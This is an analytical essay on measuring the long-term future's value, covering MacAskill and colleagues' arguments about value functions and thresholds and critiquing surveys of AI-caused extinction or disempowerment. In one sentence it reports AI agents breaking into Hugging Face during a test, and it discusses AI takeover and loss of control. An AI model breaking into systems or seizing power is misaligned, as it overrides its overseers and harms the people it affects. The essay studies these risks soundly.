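These inputs are the author's judgements, not survey results. He describes a survival probability above 80% and an F below 10% as close to his own views, and he thinks many people share the first estimate. The ratio depends heavily on F. With S at 0.8, the two gains would be equal if F were also 0.8, and certain survival would be worth almost five times as much as perfect flourishing if F were 0.95.

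The ratio also depends on which futures count as surviving. Suppose that 30 of the 80 percentage points of survival probability belong to futures in which humanity lives on as a small, pleasant civilization that achieves almost none of the attainable value. If these futures count as surviving, S is 0.8 and F is 0.1. If they count as a near-total loss of value, S is 0.5 and F rises to 0.16, because the same total value is averaged over fewer futures. The ratio falls from 36 to about 5, although the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed.

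We also can't work out the chance of a mostly-great future from F, because F is an average. If v is never negative, an F of 10% means that at most 20% of surviving futures can have a v of 50% or more. With S at 80%, the overall chance of a mostly-great future is at most 16%, and the chance of reaching a 20% threshold is at most 40%. Both chances are zero if every surviving future has a v of exactly 10%.

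One of MacAskill's further arguments would raise the ratio. A world that only just avoids extinction thanks to somebody's efforts is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worth less than that of an average surviving world. If F were 0.05 in these rescued worlds and 0.1 elsewhere, the gain from certain survival would halve and the ratio would be 72. He still claims only that work on survival and work on flourishing have roughly similar priority, not that flourishing should come first. He regards the best argument against his position as the possibility that nobody can close the gap between the actual and the best future, however large it is.

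### Value as a product of factors

The case for a low F starts from how few futures would be mostly great if nobody aimed at one. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible futures in which humanity survives and people try no harder than today to bring about the best outcome. They call a moral view fussy if less than about 1% of those futures, weighted by probability, are mostly great on that view, and easygoing if many are.

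This 1% is not a forecast, since people may well try harder. Aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

Even the common-sense utopia, where everybody is happy and free, could have a flaw that removes most of its value. It has about a hundred billion people at a time, which is a tiny population if the best future fills billions of galaxies. Its inhabitants might own digital minds and treat them as software. Giving those minds full voting rights is also risky, because they could soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. People might fill the world with machines that feel only bliss, and lose nearly everything if knowledge and friendship also matter, or they might choose rich, difficult lives when only bliss matters. Few of these choices have a safe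 option that most reasonable moral views would approve of.

People living in a future that falls short of these thresholds might not notice anything wrong. Through most of history, people lived in societies with slavery or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. The two authors think the suffering of farmed animals today may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare.

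Forethought treats the value of the future as a product of factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to show how a single flaw can greatly reduce it. It compares this to a person who has severe depression but whose life is otherwise going well, and who may be much worse off than an average of the factors would suggest. In its toy model, N independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of the factors has an expected value of 0.5 for any N, but the expected value of the future is 1/2^N. With five factors, that is about 3% of the theoretical maximum.

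Applying the 99.99th-percentile mark to this model gives the following results.

| Number of factors | Average future, as a share of the theoretical maximum | Best feasible future, as a share of the theoretical maximum | Chance that v ≥ 20% | Chance that v ≥ 50% | Chance that v ≥ 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 92% | 24% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% | 64% | 6% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
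| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 0.6% | 0.08% | 0.01% |

With ten factors, the benchmark drops to 11% of the theoretical maximum, because even the best one in ten thousand futures does badly on at least one factor. High thresholds are still very hard to reach. With five factors, raising the threshold from 20% to 50% cuts the chance of reaching it by a factor of about nine.

The 0.6% chance of a mostly-great future depends heavily on treating the five factors as independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also be better than average at protecting freedom and thinking about welfare. If all five factors always had the same value, the chance would be 13%. The real figure presumably lies between the two, if value is a product of factors at all. Someone who thinks great happiness can make up for a lack of diversity would add the factors instead of multiplying them, and would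 find mostly-great futures far more likely.

### How value grows with resources

A second argument concerns the value function, which assigns an amount of value to each possible future. On an unbounded linear view, such as classical utilitarianism, doubling a civilization's resources doubles the value of the best outcome it can achieve, without limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the attainable value.

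Holding all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because people could use them inefficiently. If the best use of a star produces ten times as much value as a typical use, a civilization that fills every galaxy with typical uses has a v of only 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the true gap is probably large. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. Present human experience is weak evidence about the best that any mind could feel, but it suggests that the best experiences can be far better than typical ones.

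Linear views have an unwelcome consequence, because their holders must rate a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia around one star. One way to avoid this is to let value grow more slowly as resources increase. An invented example shows how much that can change v. Humanity keeps a millionth of the cosmic endowment, uses it well, and loses the rest for good. On a linear view, v is 0.0001%. Someone else thinks that extra resources matter less the more a civilization already has, and uses the formula

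v = ln(1 + sN) / ln(1 + N)

where s is the share kept, here a millionth, and N is the size of the whole endowment in some unit. If N is 10^10, humanity keeps 10^4 units and v is 9.2/23.0, or about 40%. If N is 10^20, it keeps 10^14 units and v is about 70%.

| Value function | v | Meets 20%? | Meets 50%? | Meets 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in resources | 0.0001% | no | no | no |
| Logarithmic, N = 10^10 | 40% | yes | no | no |
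| Logarithmic, N = 10^20 | 70% | yes | yes | no |

The same future fails a 20% test in the first row and passes it in the others. People can agree on the size of the universe and still use the two different values of N, because there are roughly 10^10 reachable galaxies, containing roughly 10^22 stars. Counting galaxies gives a v of about 40%, and counting stars gives a little over 70%.

Changing the unit can't make a future better, so the choice of unit must involve an implicit moral judgement. In this formula, value grows almost in proportion to resources until a civilization has about one unit, and much more slowly after that. Choosing galaxies therefore implies that a civilization with half a galaxy would gain a lot by doubling in size, while choosing stars implies that most of the benefits of growth come much earlier. Someone who chooses galaxies should be indifferent between keeping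 a millionth of the resources for certain and a 40% chance of keeping everything, with extinction otherwise. Many people in the dispute over why 20% is okay and 0.00002% is not may have been relying on different value functions of this kind without stating them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside functions like the logarithm, which have no upper limit, because they think these have most of the problems of both linear and bounded views. They give more attention to functions with a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the value of the entire universe, it makes almost no practical difference. The universe probably contains a vast number of alien civilizations that we'll never meet, so anything humanity adds changes the total only slightly. Over such a small change the function is nearly a straight line, so the view is linear in practice.

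The ceiling could instead apply only to the value that humanity itself adds. If it is low enough, a modest civilization can achieve most of the value it allows. But when outcomes are uncertain, one choice can oddly count as worse than another even though, for every level of total value, it gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching that level.

### Adding up goods and bads

A ceiling on the value of good things doesn't determine how to count the bad things alongside them. Suppose a civilization spreads to all 10^22 stars within reach, things go wonderfully around nearly all of them, and one star's worth of resources produces suffering. Suppose also that a common-sense utopia around one star achieves half the maximum value.

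If we apply the ceiling to goods and bads separately, the goods score almost 1. One star's worth of bads scores −0.5, because it is as bad as the small utopia is good. The total is about 0.5, so any further suffering would stop the future from being mostly great, even though all but one part in 10^22 of it went well.

If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling, the suffering around one star hardly matters and v stays close to 1. This joint method gives an easygoing view, but it has an implication that MacAskill and Moorhouse find hard to believe. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it out is worth zero, but adding one small utopia around another star would make that future mostly great.

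If the value of the future has an upper limit but no lower limit, human survival can also look bad. In their 2026 paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi argue that a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, however large it already is, so there is probably no limit to how bad the future could be. If the common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, a hell that used all 10^22 star systems would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Human survival would then be worse than extinction in expectation if the chance of such a hell were above one in 10^22.

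MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy. They show that easygoing views have serious problems, but fussy views do too. Some imply that we should trade a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of something bigger. And even if most kinds of value function are fussy, that doesn't tell us how likely each kind is to be right. Someone who is very sure that a common-sense utopia would be mostly great may reasonably accept a strange result about galaxies of misery to keep that judgement.

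### When nobody knows which value function is right

Most people who have thought about this are unsure, and would like a v that reflects their uncertainty. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three views, each with a probability of one third. One is unbounded, one has a ceiling, and one has a ceiling and a floor. They score the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on the first view and at 0.8 on the other two. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction 0 on every view, the average is

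(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53

so the common-sense utopia counts as mostly great, though only just.

This calculation assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, which is hard to defend. Astronomers learned around the 1920s that the universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded view, that discovery made the best future more than a billion times better. If we still set the best future's value at 1, the value of everything of a familiar size falls to less than a billionth of what it was, and the unbounded view loses nearly all influence over ordinary choices. It seems absurd that learning the universe is larger should reduce the influence of a view on which size matters.

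Both methods that the authors find more plausible give the unbounded view more weight. If the gap between extinction and the best future is ten times as large on that view as on the other two, the common-sense utopia's v drops from 53% to about 13%. If the gap is a thousand times as large, v is under 0.2%. In either case, an outcome that previously counted as mostly great falls below even a 20% threshold, although its description and the probabilities of the three views have not changed.

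The choice of method also affects which plan looks better. A cautious plan might give a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, with eutopia and extinction at 5% each. A bolder plan might give a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of a terrible dystopia. With the simple average, the bolder plan is far worse than certain extinction, because the dystopia is so bad on the view that sets no lower limit on value. With one of the other methods, the plans are about equally good, and with the third, the bolder plan is much better. The authors draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

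### Do futures fall into two clusters?

MacAskill and Assadi, writing for Forethought, state the dichotomy precisely as the claim that, whatever we do, the value civilization adds to the universe will very probably fall in one of two clusters, one near zero and one at some high value, with little in between. If the dichotomy held, as Bensinger assumed when he left "drastically less" undefined, it would hardly matter where the threshold was set.

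Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. The reason he gave to expect a sharp division is that many sufficiently good civilizations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a civilization that reaches 1% of attainable value will usually go on to reach about 90%.

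MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator. He might never find out what is good, or find out and not care. If he suspected that good arguments would change his mind, he could arrange never to hear them. One defence of Bostrom's idea is that selfish wants take few resources to satisfy, so even a ruler with weak moral feelings would devote most of a galaxy's resources to moral goals. But these might be the wrong goals, such as building endless temples to his favourite god. Some selfish wants also have no limit when many people share them. For example, only one person can be the richest, so a contest for that position could use up any amount of resources.

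The dichotomy would also follow if the best use of resources were so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it had much value. MacAskill and Assadi test a version in which the best uses are more than a thousand times as good as the average of the rest, and they end up agnostic about it. Almost all arrangements of matter are worthless, but most are also very unlikely. Similarly, most ways to arrange steel don't make a car, but that is no reason to doubt that General Motors can build one. People's perception of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. Being agnostic here is compatible with a fussy view, because a mostly-great future is already hard to reach if typical uses are a tenth as good as the best.

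Their first general argument against the dichotomy is that different groups may divide the resources. Let q be the share held by groups that use it in the best way, and e the value of everyone else's use compared with theirs. Then

v = q + (1 − q)e

If e is 0.001 and q is 30%, v is about 30%. That meets a 20% threshold but not a 50% one, even though each part of the universe is either superb or nearly worthless. An early change in who gets what could raise q from 30% to 31% and add about one percentage point to v without preventing any catastrophe. The division might also last indefinitely, because star systems are far apart and may be easy for their first owners to defend, for example with dust clouds.

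The second argument is that moderate doubt about the dichotomy is enough to make the threshold matter. A forecaster might put 50% on the dichotomy, with v equally likely to be 0 or 1 if it holds, and 50% on v being equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Her probability that v meets the threshold would then be 65% for a threshold of 20%, 50% for 50% and 30% for 90%. If she were certain of the dichotomy, it would be 50% for all three.

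MacAskill and Assadi consider this argument "too quick". If the best futures are far better in the worlds where the dichotomy holds, then those worlds could dominate the expected value, and we should act almost as if the dichotomy were certain. They answer that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. A view on which the best use is a thousand times better than the rest would be outweighed by one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, and that view by one on which it is ten billion times better, because nobody can be confident enough to rule these out. The expected value of the best future might then not be finite.

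MacAskill made a related point in a forum comment on a model in which the value of the future is its average value over time multiplied by its duration. Duration may well be all or nothing, because humanity could die out within a thousand years or survive for billions. The average could be anywhere from −100% to 100%, so he thinks it makes sense to focus on drastic changes to the duration but not to the average. The model's author replied that most existential catastrophes short of extinction also fit the model, because they leave a long future with little value, though those that lead to a vastly negative future are harder to fit.

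### Weaker versions of Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of an "OK outcome" needs less support if it is only a rule of thumb, as he described it. One reader of MacAskill and Assadi's paper objected that a rule of thumb can't be false, only more or less reliable than other rules. The reader thought the paper made a fair case against the stronger claim that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should follow the rule, but hadn't shown that people would do better in practice by following the paper's suggestions.

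The reader offered a weaker dichotomy, limited to things that people could lock in with predictable long-term effects and that would move us away from the best outcomes. The reader suggested that most of these would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been otherwise, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. Exceptions include an even split of the universe between a good civilization and a useless one, and the world government that permanently reduces the future's value by 5%. If such exceptions are rare, preventing catastrophes may still be a good guide to most decisions, but neither side has shown how rare they are.

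Another reader thought the division of resources could support the dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi seem to have a few large groups in mind, but there might be a vast number of small ones. If each group independently has a 30% chance of using its territory perfectly and otherwise wastes it, the expected v is 30% however many groups there are. With three groups, v could easily be 0%, 33% or 67%, but with ten thousand it would almost certainly be between 28% and 32%.

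Futures then fall into two clusters, one at zero for extinction and one at about 30% of the best feasible future for survival. If nobody can shift the average of the upper cluster, as this reader suspects, the best way to improve the future is to prevent extinction, and Bostrom's rule works well. But although every surviving future passes the 20% test, none is mostly great. This result again depends on the groups being independent, since a single idea that spread to all of them before they separated could move the whole upper cluster.

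A third reader defended the rule on practical grounds, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. This is a reason to use a low bar in negotiations, such as avoiding catastrophe, even if v varies continuously.

### Can an astronomically good future be a catastrophe?

An older argument, from 2020 and 2021, was about what to call a future that is wonderful by present standards but far from the best. Dickens (2020), in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, called a future "disappointing" if humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never realizes its potential. Humanity might stay in the solar system, or fill the galaxy with people whose bodies use energy as wastefully as ours do. He accepted that such a future might technically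 be an existential catastrophe, but kept the terms separate because people who work on existential risk mostly try to prevent sudden disasters, which wouldn't make a disappointing future much less likely.

In a December 2021 comment on the essay, William Kiely pointed out that many disappointing futures would be astronomically good. He imagined counting a year in the lives of the billion happiest people of 2020 as 10^9 units of value, and calling a future astronomically good if it was worth more than 10^30 units. Such a future could still be worth less than 1% of the best one. It felt wrong to him to say that an existential catastrophe had occurred before all the good things happened, so he wanted to use the term in a way that excluded astronomically good futures.

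Michael St. Jules replied that if this feels wrong, the feeling is probably evidence against maximizing expected total welfare. He thinks the term is meant to convey what is at stake. If the default future is worth 10^30 and the best is worth 10^33, then v is 0.1%, and getting the default instead of the best loses 999 times as much value as going extinct instead of getting the default. A total utilitarian who calls only extinction a catastrophe therefore leaves out the much larger loss.

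Kiely's usage fits the everyday meaning of "catastrophe", and St. Jules's fits the arithmetic of a linear view. Using separate terms for survival and for a mostly great future avoids this conflict. A future with a v of 10% can count as survival in MacAskill's sense without being mostly great, and nobody has to call it a catastrophe. This doesn't work at 0.1%, because a future with so little of the attainable value looks like a near-total loss, which is how MacAskill defines not surviving.

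Another commenter, Linch, argued that even a very low threshold could lead to extreme pessimism. Someone who adds up welfare linearly needs a specific idea of flourishing, and a universe optimized for one such idea would probably achieve far less than 1% of the possible value according to most others. If success means achieving more than 1% of the value of the best future, judged by Linch's own considered values, the chance of success might be under 1% and existential risk over 99%, even if AI alignment and global cooperation both go well. Linch noted that hardly anyone believes this, suspected that the argument was missing a step, and added that people could postpone the question until after long reflection.

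St. Jules suggested dividing the future among the plausible views in proportion to how likely each is to be right, and optimizing each part separately. With n equally likely views, each would get about 1/n of what it could have had, provided that no view's ideal is terrible by another's standards and that people don't waste resources fighting over the shares. Three views would get about 33% each, which meets the 20% threshold but not the 50% one. Ten views would get about 10% each, which meets Linch's 1% threshold but not 20% or 50%. Trades between the groups, or overlaps in what they value, could raise these figures.

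## Surveys that ask about extinction or disempowerment instead of value

Most published probabilities that AI will go badly come from questions that either describe an event, such as human extinction or the death of a tenth of the world's population, or offer broad verbal categories, such as "extremely bad". People can answer these questions without a view on value functions or on how many galaxies are within reach, so surveyors can ask thousands of researchers who have never thought about either.

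### Five categories from extremely good to extremely bad

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published in leading machine-learning venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 replies to the first survey, a response rate of 21%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies to the 2023 survey, a response rate of 15%. These respondents are experts on AI in general, whereas the two surveys from 2021 went to people who specialize in its long-term risks.

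Nearly all the respondents in 2023 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The top category was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as its example, and the bottom one was "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example. Between them came "on balance good", a roughly neutral category and "on balance bad".

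Respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group put at least 5% on "extremely bad". The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the median for "extremely bad" was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, while the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in the two later surveys.

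The five categories have a different zero from the value fraction v and no 100% mark, so they are not a coarse version of it. Their zero is the middle category, an impact that leaves humanity about as well off as it would have been otherwise. An outcome belongs in the top category if it is a great improvement, however far it falls short of the best attainable future. Suppose AI ends poverty and most disease, and ten billion people live very well on Earth for a million years without ever leaving it. Most respondents would surely call that extremely good, although on a totalist view its v is close to zero.

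The question is also about the impact on humanity, so it leaves out most of what cosmopolitan value includes beyond that. If humans die out and happy digital minds fill the galaxies, a respondent who follows the label has to choose "extremely bad", because its example is human extinction. Adding the probabilities of the two good categories therefore doesn't give P(v ≥ t) for any threshold t.

### Three questions about extinction or disempowerment

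Each participant in 2023 also received one of three more specific questions, chosen at random. All three ask for the probability that some cause will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ only in the cause and the deadline.

| Wording of the cause and deadline | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
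| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of those ways together. Yet the question that mentions it has the higher mean. The gap of about three percentage points is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%). Each person saw only one wording, so no one gave contradictory answers. But naming a mechanism probably helps people imagine the disaster, much as Yudkowsky feared that fifteen stories of success would make success seem more likely.

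The median exaggerates this difference because people tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and rarely with 7%. The median is 5% when 47% of respondents answer 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. A difference of four percentage points in that share therefore doubled the median.

There is a larger inconsistency between the same people's answers to the two kinds of question. In 2023, the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment, averaged over all three specific wordings, was about 16.6%. The mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%, although that category includes extinction and could include other horrors, such as endless suffering. The "extremely bad" question also assumes that HLMI will arrive, which should, if anything, raise the answer.

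Part of the gap probably comes from the format. Respondents who divide 100% among five categories must take probability from the other four to give more to the worst, and may not want to leave any empty, while those who give a single number don't have to make these trade-offs. The other explanation is that some respondents expect humanity to lose power in ways they wouldn't call extremely bad. A person who expects AI systems to take over and look after everyone kindly might count this as disempowerment in one question and "on balance good" in the other.

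Grace and colleagues point to the similar medians instead, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or comparable disempowerment. Even if that's right, most of the disempowerment they had in mind may not have been extremely bad, and the difference between the means gives some reason to doubt that it was. Researchers could find out by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately.

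Both the mean and the median describe few of the respondents well. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

### The fourth survey

AI Impacts collected answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in the same six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

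On the general wording, the mean rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3%, and the median doubled from 5% to 10%. Here too, opinion changed less than the doubling suggests. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, compared with about 47% in 2023, and the mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. If individual answers varied as much as they had in 2023, that rise is about two standard errors, which is some evidence that researchers had become more worried.

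The figures were already old when published. The respondents answered more than a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, an event that made many people take loss of control more seriously. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws on. Nobody can tell from the survey whether including more of these researchers would raise or lower the average.

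### What counts as severe disempowerment?

Extinction is fairly clear, but "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" can be read in at least two ways. "Severe" could describe how much power humanity loses, in which case AI systems making every important decision forever would qualify as a total loss, even if everyone lived in comfort. Or "similarly" could mean that the outcome has to be about as bad as extinction, which would exclude a comfortable life under AI rule.

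Suppose a respondent gives extinction a 3% chance and comfortable, permanent AI rule a 12% chance. She should answer 15% on the first reading and 3% on the second. An answer of 15% doesn't show how she divides it between the two outcomes, since someone who puts all 15% on extinction would give the same answer. Anyone who reports the result as a "chance of human extinction" assumes that respondents put all of it on extinction.

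Journalists who translate the phrase have to choose a meaning for it. Portfolio refers to a lasting and severe loss of human power. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the same survey, refers to a permanent and serious "weakening" of humanity. These meanings differ for a much smaller human population that still governed itself, which would be weakened without having lost power to anyone.

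Permanent disempowerment is the event closest to a low value fraction, since whoever controls the future largely determines its value. But either can happen without the other. AI systems that take power might go on to create civilizations of great cosmopolitan value, and the voters who leave the galaxies as wilderness haven't lost control, even if v is tiny.

### Counting the dead and the survivors

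Other forecasters have tried to avoid vague words by counting people. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

The tournament's 88 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3% for the AI experts and 4.75% for 15 people who study existential risk in general. The groups of experts were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

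These figures are lower than the means in the AI Impacts surveys, but they are for a narrower event. If an AI system ruled over ten thousand people in a reserve, that would clearly be severe disempowerment, but not extinction by the tournament's definition. The forecasts also stop at 2100. The AI Impacts question with the closest wording, which has a 100-year limit, had a median answer of 5% in 2023, not far above the AI experts' 3%. Without separate answers on disempowerment, nobody can tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the definition and how much from who answered.

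A threshold of 5,000 survivors is easier to check than one of 20% of attainable value, because people who disagree about ethics could still agree, in principle, on whether the world had crossed it. But it is no less arbitrary. The tournament would have counted 4,900 survivors as extinction, even though they might repopulate the Earth and eventually settle the galaxies, in which case only a tiny fraction of attainable value would be lost.

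Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, uses similar counts. One question in its "Ragnarök" series asks whether the human population will fall by at least 10% in any five-year period before 2100. Others ask whether AI would be the cause of such a fall, and whether a fall due to AI would reach 95%. Multiplying the answers gives the chance that AI nearly wipes out humanity this century. A forecaster who puts 20% on the fall, 30% on AI being the cause if it happens, and 50% on such a fall reaching 95% implies a 3% chance. These questions don't cover the chance that AI takes power without killing many people.

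### The institute's current panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round of questions that the panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The main question concerns a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the scale as the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people today.

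The word "directly" matters if AI is involved in almost everything. Deaths from a virus that an AI system designs and releases would count. If two countries go to war because one of them is about to build a superintelligence, AI is a cause of the war but perhaps not a direct one. The 2021 survey by Clarke and colleagues would have counted such a war if it amounted to an existential catastrophe.

The panel also made forecasts about a smaller AI disaster, financial losses from cybercrime, a slide into authoritarianism in one of the ten largest economies, and a major government restricting the release of an AI model. The question on authoritarianism comes closest to measuring lost value, because a dictatorship that AI makes permanent could ruin the long-term future without causing mass deaths. But a country can become authoritarian and recover twenty years later, so most of the probability assigned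 to this outcome likely comes from events that hardly change v.

For many of these questions, the institute asked people to assume a particular scenario for AI progress. If a forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 6% given rapid progress and at 2% given slow progress, she attributes four percentage points to the faster pace, without having to say how likely rapid progress is. A survey about value could use the same method by asking for P(v ≥ 0.2) in a world that slows AI down and in one that doesn't.

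The institute has also tried a way to resolve questions that can't be settled by counting. It asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario best matched how AI had developed. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of the rapid scenario, but changed the wording after critics pointed out that a predicted share is not a probability. An answer of 23% could mean that panellists are all sure 23% of their colleagues will choose "rapid", or that they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

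Some years after AGI arrives, a panel could judge in the same way whether the future is on course to keep 20% of its attainable value. Forecasters would then be predicting something that would happen within their lifetimes. But they would be predicting the panel's opinion, which could be wrong about v.

### A lower bar for catastrophe

Some surveys define catastrophe so broadly that their results have little to do with the long-term future. In a June 2026 study by two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 kinds of risk from AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

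A million deaths is about one in eight thousand people, which is horrifying but would leave humanity's prospects nearly unchanged. One bad year of computer crime might reach the $100 billion threshold. IDM adds that participants in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. The two results are compatible, since a $100 billion loss by 2030 can be far more likely than extinction by 2100. Readers who remember only that experts see a greater than 10% chance of "catastrophe" may well think one group is much more pessimistic than the other.

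Questions that use words instead of numbers can be unclear about the probability as well as the outcome. In a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, 36% of the 327 participants agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 1% might agree with that statement while someone who puts it at 5% might not.

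### What critics say about asking at all

The most common criticism of the AI Impacts surveys is that asking about extinction makes people take it more seriously. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The article also connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI. Critics of the movement think that attention to speculative futures distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

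The 2023 results partly support the complaint about framing, which can explain why the averages are so high but not why so many researchers see a real chance of disaster. When extinction was only an example in the "extremely bad" category, one of five, respondents gave that category a mean of 9%, compared with about 16.6% when they were asked about extinction or disempowerment directly. But the result that Scientific American itself mentions, that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, doesn't depend on the direct question. In the five-category version, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least 5%.

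An experiment connected with the 2022 tournament gives a stronger reason for doubt. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put (six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and one in twenty million). They gave much lower numbers when they first saw the odds of other rare events.

Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect could influence their own respondents to a lesser degree. They think technical training should reduce it, and they note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. Those higher numbers are only weak reassurance, because people who already expect a disaster have more reason to think about it. A better test would be to show half of the next survey's respondents the odds of an asteroid strike or a fatal lightning strike.

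Critics also ask whether the people who reply are typical. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, the leader of the surveys responds to what she considers common misunderstandings. She thinks these have led people to underestimate how robust the method is, and that AI Impacts' brief account of the 2022 survey may have contributed. The journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys reports that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. A 15% response rate is also normal for such a large survey; about 10% is typical.

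Comparing groups can show whether, for example, senior researchers were less likely to reply than junior ones, but it can't easily show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than unworried ones of the same age and background, because nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't answer. The mean depends a good deal on this. If the mean for the general question in 2023 was 16.2% among respondents and would have been 8% among people who ignored the invitation, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 9%.

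A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. This does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because the two questions measure different things. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation first, because she sees it every day and is nearly certain that it will do harm.

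The fourth AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals. Answers like these are useful for learning what researchers think is most urgent, but they can't replace a probability in an expected value calculation, where even a small chance of losing nearly everything may outweigh a near-certain smaller harm.

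The objection that nobody can give a meaningful probability for an unprecedented event is harder to answer. There are no earlier AI takeovers to count, and Portfolio notes that AI Impacts itself warns that even expert judgements may be inaccurate here. The objection would be even stronger against P(v ≥ 0.2), which also requires a guess about ethics and the limits of technology. But people who decide how fast to build AI have to act on some view of the risk, and that view is no more reliable if they refuse to state it as a number.

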